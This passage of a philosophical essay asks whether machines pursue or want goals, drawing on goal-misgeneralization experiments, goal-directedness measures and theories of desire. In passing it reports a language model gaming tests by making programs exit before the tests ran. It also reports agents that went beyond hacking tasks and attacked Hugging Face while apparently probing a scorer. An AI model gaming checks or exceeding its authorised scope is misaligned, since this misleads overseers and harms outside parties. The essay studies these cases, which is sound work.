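Like a thermostat, the system this equation describes responds to a difference. But a thermostat's error changes the heating now, while a prediction error changes what the system will expect or do next time. The system's goal isn't simply to avoid prediction errors, since a program that always loses and has learned to expect it makes none.

A defender of the purpose version can say that learning by itself doesn't free a machine from its maker. The engineer still chose the reward, so whatever the system learns to pursue is the engineer's end. This argument assumes that the system will come to pursue whatever earned it reward in training.

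### A runner that missed the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested that assumption with a neural network they trained by reinforcement learning to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else was rewarded. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

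The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, going right had led to the coin, and going right was apparently easier to learn than going to the coin. But the network missed the coin slightly less often than a player who couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence.

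The result depended heavily on the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of them, the network missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper with a similar title, repeated the experiment with the same result. It also found that if the coin appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the network later went to coins anywhere in the level.

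A similar experiment with mazes makes it less plausible that the network had no end of its own, only a habit of pressing the button that moves the player right. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network still went to the corner. Each maze was different, so no fixed series of turns would have got it there. This kind of behaviour meets the test of plasticity.

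In another game, the network collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the network routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and fetching them delayed the reward. People can come to treat money in a similar way. They first want it for what it buys, and sometimes keep collecting it after they have more than they could spend.

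The engineers' reward may not fully specify what the system should pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained a network in a maze where the reward was always a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The rewards had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so the preference came from something about the network or the training method.

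It can also be hard to say what a network has learned to pursue. The part of the CoinRun network that predicted reward had learned to associate it with a particular location, while the part that chose the moves had learned to go right. So there was no single reference value that someone could read off like the setting on a thermostat.

The engineers did cause the network to run to the wall by putting the coin next to it, as the defender can point out. But the purpose version is about what the engineers wanted, and nobody made the first CoinRun network in order to have it run past coins, so going right wasn't a derived goal. Langosco and colleagues did expect the network to run past coins, because they wanted to demonstrate the problem, but the same thing would have happened to someone who had put the coin by the wall without thinking.

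Researchers have compared their neural networks with people, who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible, although evolution selected them for reproducing. This bears on Dennett's claim that people's goals derive from natural selection, because even if selection had purposes, they would differ from those of the people it produced.

### Unwanted ends in recent systems

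A system can also pursue exactly what earns the reward without doing what the people who chose the reward wanted. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that they had trained a language model to write working programs by rewarding it when the programs passed automatic tests. The model learned, among other tricks, to make a program stop early, so that the tests never ran and the attempt still counted as a success.

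In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. It is harder to say how they acquired this aim. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to determine, among other things, whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the behaviour.

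## Whether ascribing a goal explains what a machine does

METR explained the attack on Hugging Face partly by what the agents were trying to learn. In principle, an engineer could explain the same attack by listing every calculation the computers carried out, without mentioning any aim. It is unclear what the aim would then add to the explanation. The same problem arises for people if all their movements have physical causes.

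### Malcolm's man on the ladder

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm thought that a complete physical explanation would leave nothing for desires to explain. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968), he imagined a future theory of the nervous system that gives a sufficient cause for every human movement except those an outside force produces. The theory includes nerves, muscles and chemical changes, but no desires or goals.

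In his example, the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, and the man climbs a ladder. We would ordinarily say that he climbed because he wanted his hat back. Malcolm argued that this can't be right if the theory is true:

1. The theory gives a sufficient physical cause for each of the man's movements on the ladder.
2. So he would have moved in exactly the same way if he hadn't wanted his hat.
3. If a desire causes a movement, the movement would not have happened without the desire.
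4. So wanting his hat did not cause him to climb.

*Malcolm's Argument* applies this reasoning to machines. Anything a machine does has, in principle, a physical explanation, so no machine acts autonomously, in the sense of acting because of its own goals. But this doesn't support the view that the designer, rather than the machine, has the goals, because the same reasoning would apply to her.

Malcolm argued that asserting something is an intentional act, so if the theory were true, nobody could assert that it was, or have a reason to. He found this strange but didn't conclude that the theory must be false, because the world might have contained only creatures whose movements it explained.

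Malcolm also argued that laws about nerves could never be more basic than explanations by desire. If a man wants his hat and believes he has to climb a ladder to get it, and nothing prevents him, he will climb. Malcolm thought this is true because of what "want" means, and so can't depend on facts about nerves. But even if the general principle doesn't depend on nerves, whether this man wants his hat may well depend on them. Similarly, poisons by definition harm people who swallow enough of them, but chemistry still explains why arsenic is a poison.

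### Goldman's reply

The philosopher Alvin Goldman replied in 1969 that a desire can be necessary for a movement even if a brain state is sufficient for it. He accepted step 3, except where two causes are each enough on their own, but he denied that step 2 follows from step 1. Suppose the brain state that makes the man climb never occurs in someone who doesn't want his hat. Then if the man hadn't wanted it, he wouldn't have been in that state and would have stayed on the ground.

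The same is true of a bursting balloon. A physicist could explain how every bit of the rubber moved by describing the molecules that hit it, without mentioning pressure. Yet the balloon wouldn't have burst if the pressure had been lower, because the molecules would then have hit it less hard or less often.

Malcolm considered several ways of tying desires to brain states. In one, the same brain state causes both a man's desire for his hat and his climbing to fetch it. Malcolm objected that people might then always do the opposite of what they intended, which is absurd. But that could not happen if a state counts as wanting the hat partly because it tends to make the man fetch it. Malcolm's own principle about wanting suggests a similar view.

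Something can be necessary for a movement without causing it. Active nerve cells give off a little heat, so the man couldn't have been in that brain state without it, but the heat doesn't move his legs. Goldman's reply therefore defeats Malcolm's argument without proving that desires explain anything. Malcolm admitted in a postscript that he hadn't really proved the two kinds of explanation incompatible.

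We can explain what a thermostat does by its mechanism or by its goal. An electrician can explain why the heater came on at six in the morning by describing contacts and currents. It also came on because the room was colder than the setting on the dial, and it would have stayed off if someone had set the dial lower. The two explanations don't compete, because the position of the dial is one of the things the electrician describes.

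### Ascribing goals in order to predict

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, argued in 1979 that we may ascribe beliefs and wants to a machine when this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He thought doing so was useful when it helped us understand, predict or repair the machine. He ascribed beliefs to thermostats, such as the belief that the room is too cold. He agreed that we can understand a thermostat without talking this way, but he thought simple cases were a good place to work out definitions.

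Dennett's test for whether a thing really has beliefs and desires was whether we can reliably and usefully predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent. He called this the intentional stance, in which we work out what the thing would do, given its beliefs and desires. He distinguished it from two other ways of predicting. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as it should, so we predict that an alarm clock will ring at the time someone set.

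To explain what the intentional stance (predicting behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires) adds to physics, Daniel Dennett imagined Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Earth. A woman answers the phone and learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and will buy wine on the way. A human listener can immediately predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians can predict this too, but only with an enormous calculation, and they would be amazed that the human didn't need one. They would also miss that the result would have been the same if the husband had taken another road or a taxi.

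One objection is that a stone lying on a path behaves exactly as it would if it wanted to stay there. Dennett answered that ascribing this desire to the stone gives us no predictions we couldn't already make. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) later turned the comparison between the stances into a calculation, and it also discusses a falling stone. If we say that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the curve directly.

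A thermostat's mechanism ("start heating if the room is too cold") and its goal ("keep the room close to the setting") are about equally simple to describe. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, has a part that proposes moves and plays well even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that part would mostly be a long list of numbers with no obvious pattern, while "it wants to win" takes four words. But the shorter description helps us predict its next move only if we can work out which moves are good.

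### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. They compared two ways of describing its path. As a "device", the triangle chooses its next move based on what is in front of it and the move it has just made. With 24 such situations and four possible moves in each, there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. As an "agent", the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some mistakes.

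The calculation starts by giving the two descriptions equal probability and then uses Bayes' rule:

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)].

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favored the device description by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds favored the agent description by about 940 to one. They also favored the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the route was difficult and few simple rules would have led there.

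Orseau and colleagues say that the probability that something is an agent depends on the observer's background knowledge. On one path, the triangle started towards one balloon and then went to another. The agent description fitted this path much better than the device description if the observer assumed that agents can change their goals, but worse if not. The method has no third option, so it classed a triangle that moved at random as a device, with a probability of 92 per cent, although neither description fitted well.

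An experimenter could steer the triangle in circles to test the method. The experimenter would have a purpose, but the method would still classify the triangle as a device. The result therefore shows which description predicts the path, but not whose purpose the path serves.

### A measure of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett's idea, but it measures how goal-directed a system is rather than the probability that it is an agent. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, depends on how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

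A utility function U represents the goal by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Many ways of behaving achieve the same average utility, and the method uses the most random of these, so that it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. For a single decision, this model chooses option d in situation s with probability

π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s]),

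where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of option d, and the sum runs over all the options. If β is 0, the model chooses at random. As β increases, it chooses the best option more and more reliably. If there are n options, the goal-directedness of the system's actual behaviour is

max over β of E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)],

where the average is over what the system actually does.

Consider a simplified version of Braitenberg's cart. A lamp appears on the left or the right with equal probability, and the cart turns left or right. Turning towards the lamp has a utility of 1 and turning away has a utility of −1. If the cart turns towards the lamp 90 per cent of the time, whichever side it is on, the model that predicts it best does the same. The score is

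0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37.

The unit is the nat, which is the unit of information when one uses natural logarithms. MacDermott and colleagues work out a similar example, in which a mouse goes towards some cheese 80 per cent of the time and scores 0.19. Other carts score as follows:

| What the cart does | How often it turns towards the lamp | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
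| Always turns towards the lamp | 100% | 0.69 |
| Usually turns towards the lamp | 90% | 0.37 |
| Always turns left | 50% | 0 |
| Always turns away from the lamp | 0% | 0.69 |

The cart that always turns left is completely predictable, but assuming that it seeks light doesn't help predict it. The cart that always turns away from the light gets the maximum score because β can be negative, and a cart that avoids light so reliably is unlikely to do so by accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead.

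The score measures evidence. If the 90 per cent cart makes ten turns, nine of them towards the lamp, the model in which it usually seeks light makes this sequence about 40 times as probable as random turning does. A single turn would be very weak evidence.

### How the algorithm works and what it found

The algorithm finds the best value of β by trial and adjustment. The 90 per cent cart has an average utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If β starts at 0, the model turns at random and averages 0, so the algorithm raises β. When β is 0.8, the model averages about 0.66, which is still too low. The averages match when β is about 1.10, and the model then turns towards the lamp 90 per cent of the time.

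When a system makes a series of decisions, the algorithm works backwards from the last one, so that the value of each move includes what it makes possible later. If the goal is unknown, a neural network can represent the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network along with β. This search may miss the best-fitting goal, so it gives only a lower bound.

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on a four-by-ten grid. The player starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right corner without stepping onto a cliff along the top row, while a wind sometimes blows the player upwards. The player gains 10 points for reaching the goal, and loses 10 for each cliff square and 1 for every other square.

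In the first experiment, the player chose a growing proportion of its moves at random. With 10 per cent random moves, it scored 2.4 for the game's own goal, and with 50 per cent it scored 0.2. When the algorithm could look for any goal, the scores were 26.1 and 2.9. The difference at 10 per cent is large for a player that was mostly playing the game as well as possible. This is probably because, in the model, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, while a random move is as likely to take the player off a cliff as anywhere else.

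In the second experiment, the player always played as well as possible, but the goal grew from one square to four. The score for the game's goal fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three. MacDermott and colleagues explain that hitting a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the score rose slightly to 18.9 with four squares, which their explanation doesn't predict. The version of the score that allowed for any goal stayed between 32 and 36, because the player always headed for the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if those were its only goal.

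### What the score leaves out

The score depends on which goals one considers. The cart that always turns left scores 0 for seeking light but 0.69 for turning left. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly that. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think we would learn little by measuring how far a language model, a program that has learned to produce text, aims at the text it produces.

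The measure also doesn't distinguish steering from being pushed. If the wind is equally likely to blow from the left or the right, and pointing into the wind counts as the goal, a weather vane scores 0.69, the same as a perfect light-seeking cart. Orseau and colleagues' method can do better in some cases, because it compares the goal with a mechanical rule as well as with chance. But "turn towards the brighter side" is itself a simple mechanical rule, so their method might not rate the agent description of the cart higher either. Neither method tests for a reference value or a separate supply of energy, which are better grounds for distinguishing the cart from the vane.

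A high score may also fail to carry over to new situations. During training in CoinRun, for example, "get the coin" and "go right" would have predicted the network's moves about equally well. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest measuring what a system does after someone changes its surroundings, as in the tests for persistence and plasticity.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, asked how a way of behaving, or policy, might have arisen. One can pick a policy at random, or pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that does nearly as well as possible on it. They define the goal-directedness of a policy π as

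G(π) = P(π | chosen to earn a random reward) / P(π | chosen at random).

They also consider sparse rewards, which only a few states or moves earn, because a system has to plan further ahead to get them. In one test they generated 10,000 small decision problems, each with ten states and four actions. They solved half of them, gave the rest random policies, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which policies that looked goal-directed did less. This makes sense if rewards are usually somewhere else, but a system whose goal was to stay where it was would score badly.

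Xu and Rivera then trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every word or part of a word in each text, and others from only one, which the researchers treated as similar to a sparse reward. A classifier using the models' internal activity could distinguish the two groups, even when they had trained on a different set of problems. But the classifier detected how the models had been trained, which does not by itself show that the copies that learned from less were pursuing goals.

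### Whether the measurement is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it, rather than a property of the system itself.

In some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, acting at random is as good as acting optimally, such as when a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none, or when a stone that can't move takes the mouse's place. They object that the 2024 definition by MacDermott and colleagues lets anything count as pursuing whatever it can't affect. But MacDermott and colleagues subtract what random guessing would predict. Both cases therefore score 0, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly accept, and that seems right for a stone that can't move.

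It is harder to say exactly which goal a thing has. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, cheese now, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can rule out some of these by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse first, but there will always be finer distinctions nobody has tested. Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that can watch each other. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether the first is bluffing, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out.

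A defender can reply that a measurement can depend on a choice without being a matter of opinion. A passenger walking forwards through a train might be moving at 2 miles per hour relative to the train and 62 relative to the track, and neither figure depends on who measures it. Similarly, anyone who measures the 90 per cent cart's tendency to seek light should get 0.37.

If goals are like speeds, however, there may be no single fact about what the mouse really wants, just as physicists don't think that the passenger has one true speed. Dennett could accept this when two descriptions predict equally well. Searle could not accept it about people, because he thought there must be a fact about what Jones believes when he sees an unfamiliar animal.

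Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system will settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell which task a network had learned from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a method cannot recognise a goal because too many arrangements can serve it. But sorting points into two groups is hardly pursuing a goal, and a network's weights may be less informative than its activity.

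Their better argument concerns a mouse that has learned to look for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Nothing in the mouse stands for cheese, so someone who examined only its brain might miss what it is looking for. They are still open to using these measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions.

### Whether language models do their best

A system can fail at a task because it isn't able to do it or because it doesn't try hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They defined goal-directedness as

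(R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is what the model could achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose that two blocks picked at random make a tower 15 centimetres high, a model could average 17 given how accurately it can measure, and it actually averages 16. Its score is 1/2. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it does as well as those abilities allow.

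The researchers gave eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI up to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and another was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some tasks the models had to measure the blocks first. Each measurement was typically off by a tenth of the block's height, but the models could repeat measurements without limit. For an 8-centimetre block, a single measurement is typically off by about 0.8 centimetres, and the average of 16 measurements by about 0.2.

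Everitt and colleagues estimated R* by testing the models on each part of a task separately. Every model measured a block more often when finding its height was the whole task than when it was a step in building something. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them, so it built worse towers than it could have.

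Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did better, but not as well as its separate results suggested it could. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores may not hold for newer ones.

The models may not have lacked effort, because judging when to stop measuring is also an ability, and the separate tests may not have captured it. Everitt and colleagues also point out that companies may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. In that case, a low score could mean that a model was pursuing several ends at once, much as a person might stop measuring to get home for dinner.

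A high score doesn't require anything like human motivation either. A heater that always responds to the cold as well as its parts allow would score 1. The score measures how fully a system's behaviour serves a goal that somebody has specified.

### A useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a language model's behaviour and examined its internal workings. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grids to a goal square, one step at a time, with the whole grid provided as text. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. A model that had learned only a tendency to move right, like the CoinRun network, should have done worse on some of the reflected grids.

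In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one of them had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of attempts. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grid without a key.

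This behavior resembles that of the network that kept collecting keys after it had enough to open every chest, but the explanation may be different. The instructions told the language model what keys and doors were, and a person who read them might also suspect that a key was there for a reason. If the model made the same assumption, the detour would reflect a mistaken belief about how to reach the goal square, not a desire for keys. The two explanations predict different results if someone tells the model plainly that the key does nothing.

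Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers to read the model's internal activity. They could recover a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and some of the model's upcoming moves. The model's actions mostly fitted this map. Its activity carried more information about the layout and later moves before it reasoned in words, and more about the next move afterwards.

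This is some evidence that goals can leave a trace inside a system. But information that a researcher can read from a network may play no part in what it does, just as the heat of the man's nerve cells plays no part in his climbing. A stronger test would be to change the part of the activity that represents the goal's position, leave the grid alone, and see whether the model heads for the wrong square.

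### Preferences in answers to questions

Someone had given the models in these experiments a goal, but in 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for preferences that nobody had asked for. They had language models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes and tried to fit a set of utilities to the choices. The fit was better for more capable models. Some of the preferences were disturbing, since models seemed to value people's lives differently depending on which country they lived in.

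Critics have objected to making models choose between two outcomes. Suppose a model has to choose between saving someone in one country and someone in another, and picks the person in the first country 55 per cent of the time. Over thousands of questions, this slight tendency would look like a stable preference. But if the question had allowed it, the model might nearly always have answered that the two lives were equally valuable. Asking each question in both orders helps to rule out a habit of choosing the first answer, but it doesn't solve this problem.

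It would also be useful to know whether a model's answers predict what it does, as well as what else it will answer. A desire moves its subject to bring something about, and a model that chooses between two sentences about saving lives hasn't acted to save anyone. If a model consistently ranked one outcome above another and then worked harder for it on a real task, the case for calling this a preference would be much stronger.

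### Whether a chess program wants to win

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow criticised the book in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He says Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the third chapter only that we can reason about AI as though it had wants, but in later chapters treat it as really having preferences and acting in its own interest.

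Fortnow thinks of a computer as a device that follows simple instructions and has no wants. He agrees that simple instructions can produce behaviour too complex to understand. Rice's theorem, for example, implies that no general method can tell from a program's code whether its output will have a given nontrivial property. But he argues that failing to understand a program is not evidence that it has desires. If an AI system seems to pursue goals, he says, that is a property of its training, and treating it as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

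He is right that complexity isn't evidence of desire, since the weather is complex too. But his contrast between following instructions and wanting resembles Malcolm's contrast between nerves and desires, and Goldman's reply applies to both. A program's goal may be part of its instructions. Readers of the post asked Fortnow whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computing. If brains don't, his argument would apply to people too. Where the goal came from doesn't settle the question, just as it didn't for the collie.

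The disagreement is easier to assess for a chess program than for an AI that nobody has built yet. Someone who has never read the program's code can predict that it will take an undefended queen and will probably beat a beginner. She may be unable to predict any of its cleverer moves and still be right about how the game will end. On Dennett's view, the success of such predictions is a good reason to say the program wants to win.

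Knowing the mechanism sometimes gives better predictions, though. Suppose the program looks only four moves ahead and is going to lose its queen whatever it does. It may give up a pawn, and then another, because each sacrifice delays the loss of the queen until after the fourth move, where its search doesn't reach. Anyone who expects it to choose the move with the best chance of winning won't predict these sacrifices. Assuming that it aims for the best score within four moves predicts them, and also predicts its moves when it plays well. This description still ascribes a goal to the program, but it is more accurate, and it comes from looking at the code.

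Saying that a chess program "wants to win" also predicts very little about its behavior outside the game. A person who badly wanted to win might distract her opponent or object if someone tried to stop the game. An ordinary chess program does neither, and anyone can switch it off when it is one move from checkmate. So Fortnow has good reason to distrust an argument that uses successful predictions about a game to conclude that a machine will protect its own interests. But each system has to be tested to see how far such predictions extend. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, went beyond their assigned tasks.

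## What wanting requires beyond pursuing a goal

A chess program pursues checkmate, but many people would deny that it wants checkmate the way a hungry dog wants its dinner. They must think wanting requires more than pursuing a goal. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires, partly because several things usually happen together when a person wants something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself some, she enjoys the thought of it, she keeps thinking about it, and it seems to her a good idea. Most theories identify the desire with one of these effects or with their common cause.

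### Tending to act

On the most widely held theory, to want something is to be disposed to act to get it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called trying to get something the "primitive sign" of wanting it. But people don't always try to get what they want. For example, someone who craves a mango may stay at home because the shop is too far away. So the theory requires only that she would get one if it were easy enough.

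A disposition to do something isn't enough for wanting to do it, since a person who stutters is disposed to stutter but doesn't want to. Defenders of the dispositional view therefore say that someone wants a mango if she is disposed to do whatever she believes will get her one. She goes to the fridge if she thinks there is a mango in it, and to the shop if she thinks there isn't. Stuttering doesn't depend on a person's beliefs in this way.

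We usually find out what people want by watching how their actions change with their beliefs, and this theory fits that practice. It also makes it fairly easy for a machine to count as wanting something. A chess program that gives up its queen because it has calculated that this leads to mate at least resembles someone acting on a belief.

Dennis Stampe objected that a tendency to bring something about isn't always a desire for it. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault may find himself serving that way, though he doesn't want to double-fault. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid this problem by saying that a desire has the function of producing what it is a desire for, while a belief about double faults doesn't have the function of causing them. But if functions come from history, as Millikan thinks, then Swampman, an exact duplicate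 of a person formed by chance, has no desires even when he walks to the tap.

Warren Quinn's example of Radioman is harder to answer. Radioman is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off, though he doesn't want to hear music or the news and sees nothing good about a radio being on. He would presumably go round a chair to reach the switch. The theory implies that he wants radios to be on, but his state seems more like a compulsion. The light-seeking cart's pursuit of lamps may be similar.

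### Seeing something as good

Radioman sees no good in what he does, which suggests that wanting something is believing it to be good. David Lewis argued that the two can't be the same because they respond differently to evidence. In a simplified case, Nora thinks there is an even chance that going to a meeting would be good and, independently, an even chance that she will go. A reliable friend tells her that at least one of these is true. That rules out one of four equally likely possibilities. Going would be good in two of the remaining three, so her confidence that it would be good rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

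In decision theory, how much she wants to go depends on how good things would be if she went. The friend's news rules out neither of the possibilities in which she goes, so the strength of her desire stays at 1/2 even though her belief has become stronger. Some philosophers have replied by stating the theory differently, and others doubt that decision theory measures desire.

Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid Lewis's argument by comparing desire with perception. On their view, a man wants only what seems good to him. He can believe that going to the dentist would be good even if it doesn't seem good to him, much as he can believe two lines are equal when one looks longer.

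This is difficult to apply to animals. Rats seem to want to get away from cats, but they probably have no concept of goodness. If something simpler is enough for rats, it may be enough for machines. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin asks what features a state needs to represent something as good or bad. A chess program gives each position a score and prefers high ones. But if a score counts as seeing good in a position merely because it makes the program choose that position, then Radioman's state should count too, and the theory no longer explains what is wrong with him.

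### Enjoying it

Another theory is that to want something is to be disposed to enjoy its seeming true and dislike its seeming false. Galen Strawson supports this by imagining creatures that can't act and have no tendency to try, but are pleased when the sun comes out and disappointed when it clouds over. It is natural to say that they want sunshine.

The main objection is that pleasure seems to be an effect of desire. A supporter enjoys her team's victory because she wanted the team to win, and her neighbour, who didn't care, feels nothing. If desires cause pleasure, they can't just be dispositions to feel it. Strawson could answer that the supporter is pleased because she is the sort of person who takes pleasure in such victories, but this explains less than saying that she wanted her team to win.

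The philosopher Carolyn Morillo identified pleasure with the release of dopamine, a chemical signal between nerve cells, in the brain's reward system. Since this release also helps to cause action, she concluded that pleasure plays the role of desire. Experiments on rats and mice make her view hard to accept.

### Seeking without more enjoyment

In 1998 Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson used a toxin to destroy up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two regions of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved beside their food without tube feeding. To find out whether they still enjoyed sweet things, the researchers put liquids into their mouths and recorded their facial expressions. Rats normally lick their lips at sugar and gape at something bitter, much as human babies do. The treated rats reacted like healthy ones. They also learned to gape at a sweet taste they had been given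 just before an injection that made them ill.

These rats seem to have lost the drive to seek food while still enjoying it. But losing dopamine also makes it hard to start moving, so the rats may have wanted food and been unable to go and get it.

In 2003, Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues tried the reverse, using mice with a mutation that left about 70 per cent more dopamine than usual in the gaps between nerve cells. These mice set off sooner than ordinary mice towards something sweet at the end of a runway, paused less often and went more directly to it. But they showed no more signs of enjoyment than ordinary mice when they tasted sugar. Movement problems can't explain this result, since the mutant mice were better at the runway task.

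In an earlier experiment, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein made rats eat by stimulating the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, with electrodes. While the current was on, the rats' facial reactions to sugar showed no more enjoyment than before and, if anything, more dislike.

In a 2013 study, Robinson and Berridge trained rats to expect a squirt of intensely salty liquid in their mouths just after a metal lever appeared. The rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although they hadn't tasted the salt since becoming short of it and had always found it disgusting.

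These experiments show that the strength of seeking can change without a matching change in the facial signs of enjoyment, and that an animal can seek something without remembering having enjoyed it. That counts against Morillo's identification of dopamine with pleasure. It doesn't refute the theory that desire is a disposition to pleasure, because the mutant mice still liked sugar, and rats that are short of salt show signs of enjoying it when they get some. All the animals had some capacity for pleasure, so the experiments leave open whether something that never enjoys anything could want.

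Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks when he means the pull of a reward or of a sign that one is near. Someone planning to save for a pension wants something in a different way. Carruthers similarly complains in *Pleasure and Desire* that many philosophers confuse desires that involve feeling with goal states. If he is right, the question of whether a machine can want things may need two answers, one for desires that involve feeling and one for goal states.

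### Learning from it

Unlike Morillo, Timothy Schroeder argues in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) that the reward system's activity is a form of unconscious learning, which strengthens whatever led to a reward. The system also influences action and pleasure, so he identifies desire with their common cause. On his theory, wanting something means using representations of it to drive this learning. Dretske had said something similar about the dog that learned to run towards a squeaky cupboard.

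The theory explains well why the signs of a desire can vary while the desire stays the same. A father may do less for his daughter when he is sleepy, though he wants her to be well just as much. If acting and feeling are only effects of the desire, other things, such as sleepiness, can interfere with them.

But the theory also implies that something could want sunny days even if it couldn't move and had never felt anything about the weather, whereas Strawson's creatures at least had feelings. Many philosophers think that anyone who calls this a desire is using the word for something else. Schroeder can reply, as Millikan did about functions, that he is describing desire itself, not what people have in mind when they use the word. That reply works only if desire is a single natural kind, as water is, and Berridge's experiments give some reason to doubt that it is.

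This theory gives the most support to the view that reinforcement learning systems have desires, because prediction errors change what they do next time. In CoinRun, the game in which a network learned to run to the right-hand wall, touching the coin drove the learning. Schroeder's theory therefore implies that the network wanted the coin, if it wanted anything, while the action theory implies that it wanted to get to the wall. So two theories can both imply that a machine wants something but differ on what it wants.

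But it isn't clear that the network wanted the coin. The game's code detected the coin and issued the reward, whereas a dog's own brain registers that food has arrived. If we count the code as part of the learner, the finished network no longer has what desire requires, because it plays without any reward.

### Needing something

Hans Jonas thought a machine could have any amount of feedback and still have no reason to care about the result. A living body must constantly replace its own material or die, but a clock that stops for a year is still a clock. Jonas held that only living things have needs, because only they have to act to go on existing. He thought movement turned need into desire. A plant's roots are usually in contact with what the plant needs, but a fox has to cross a field to reach a rabbit, and desire keeps the fox going until it gets there.

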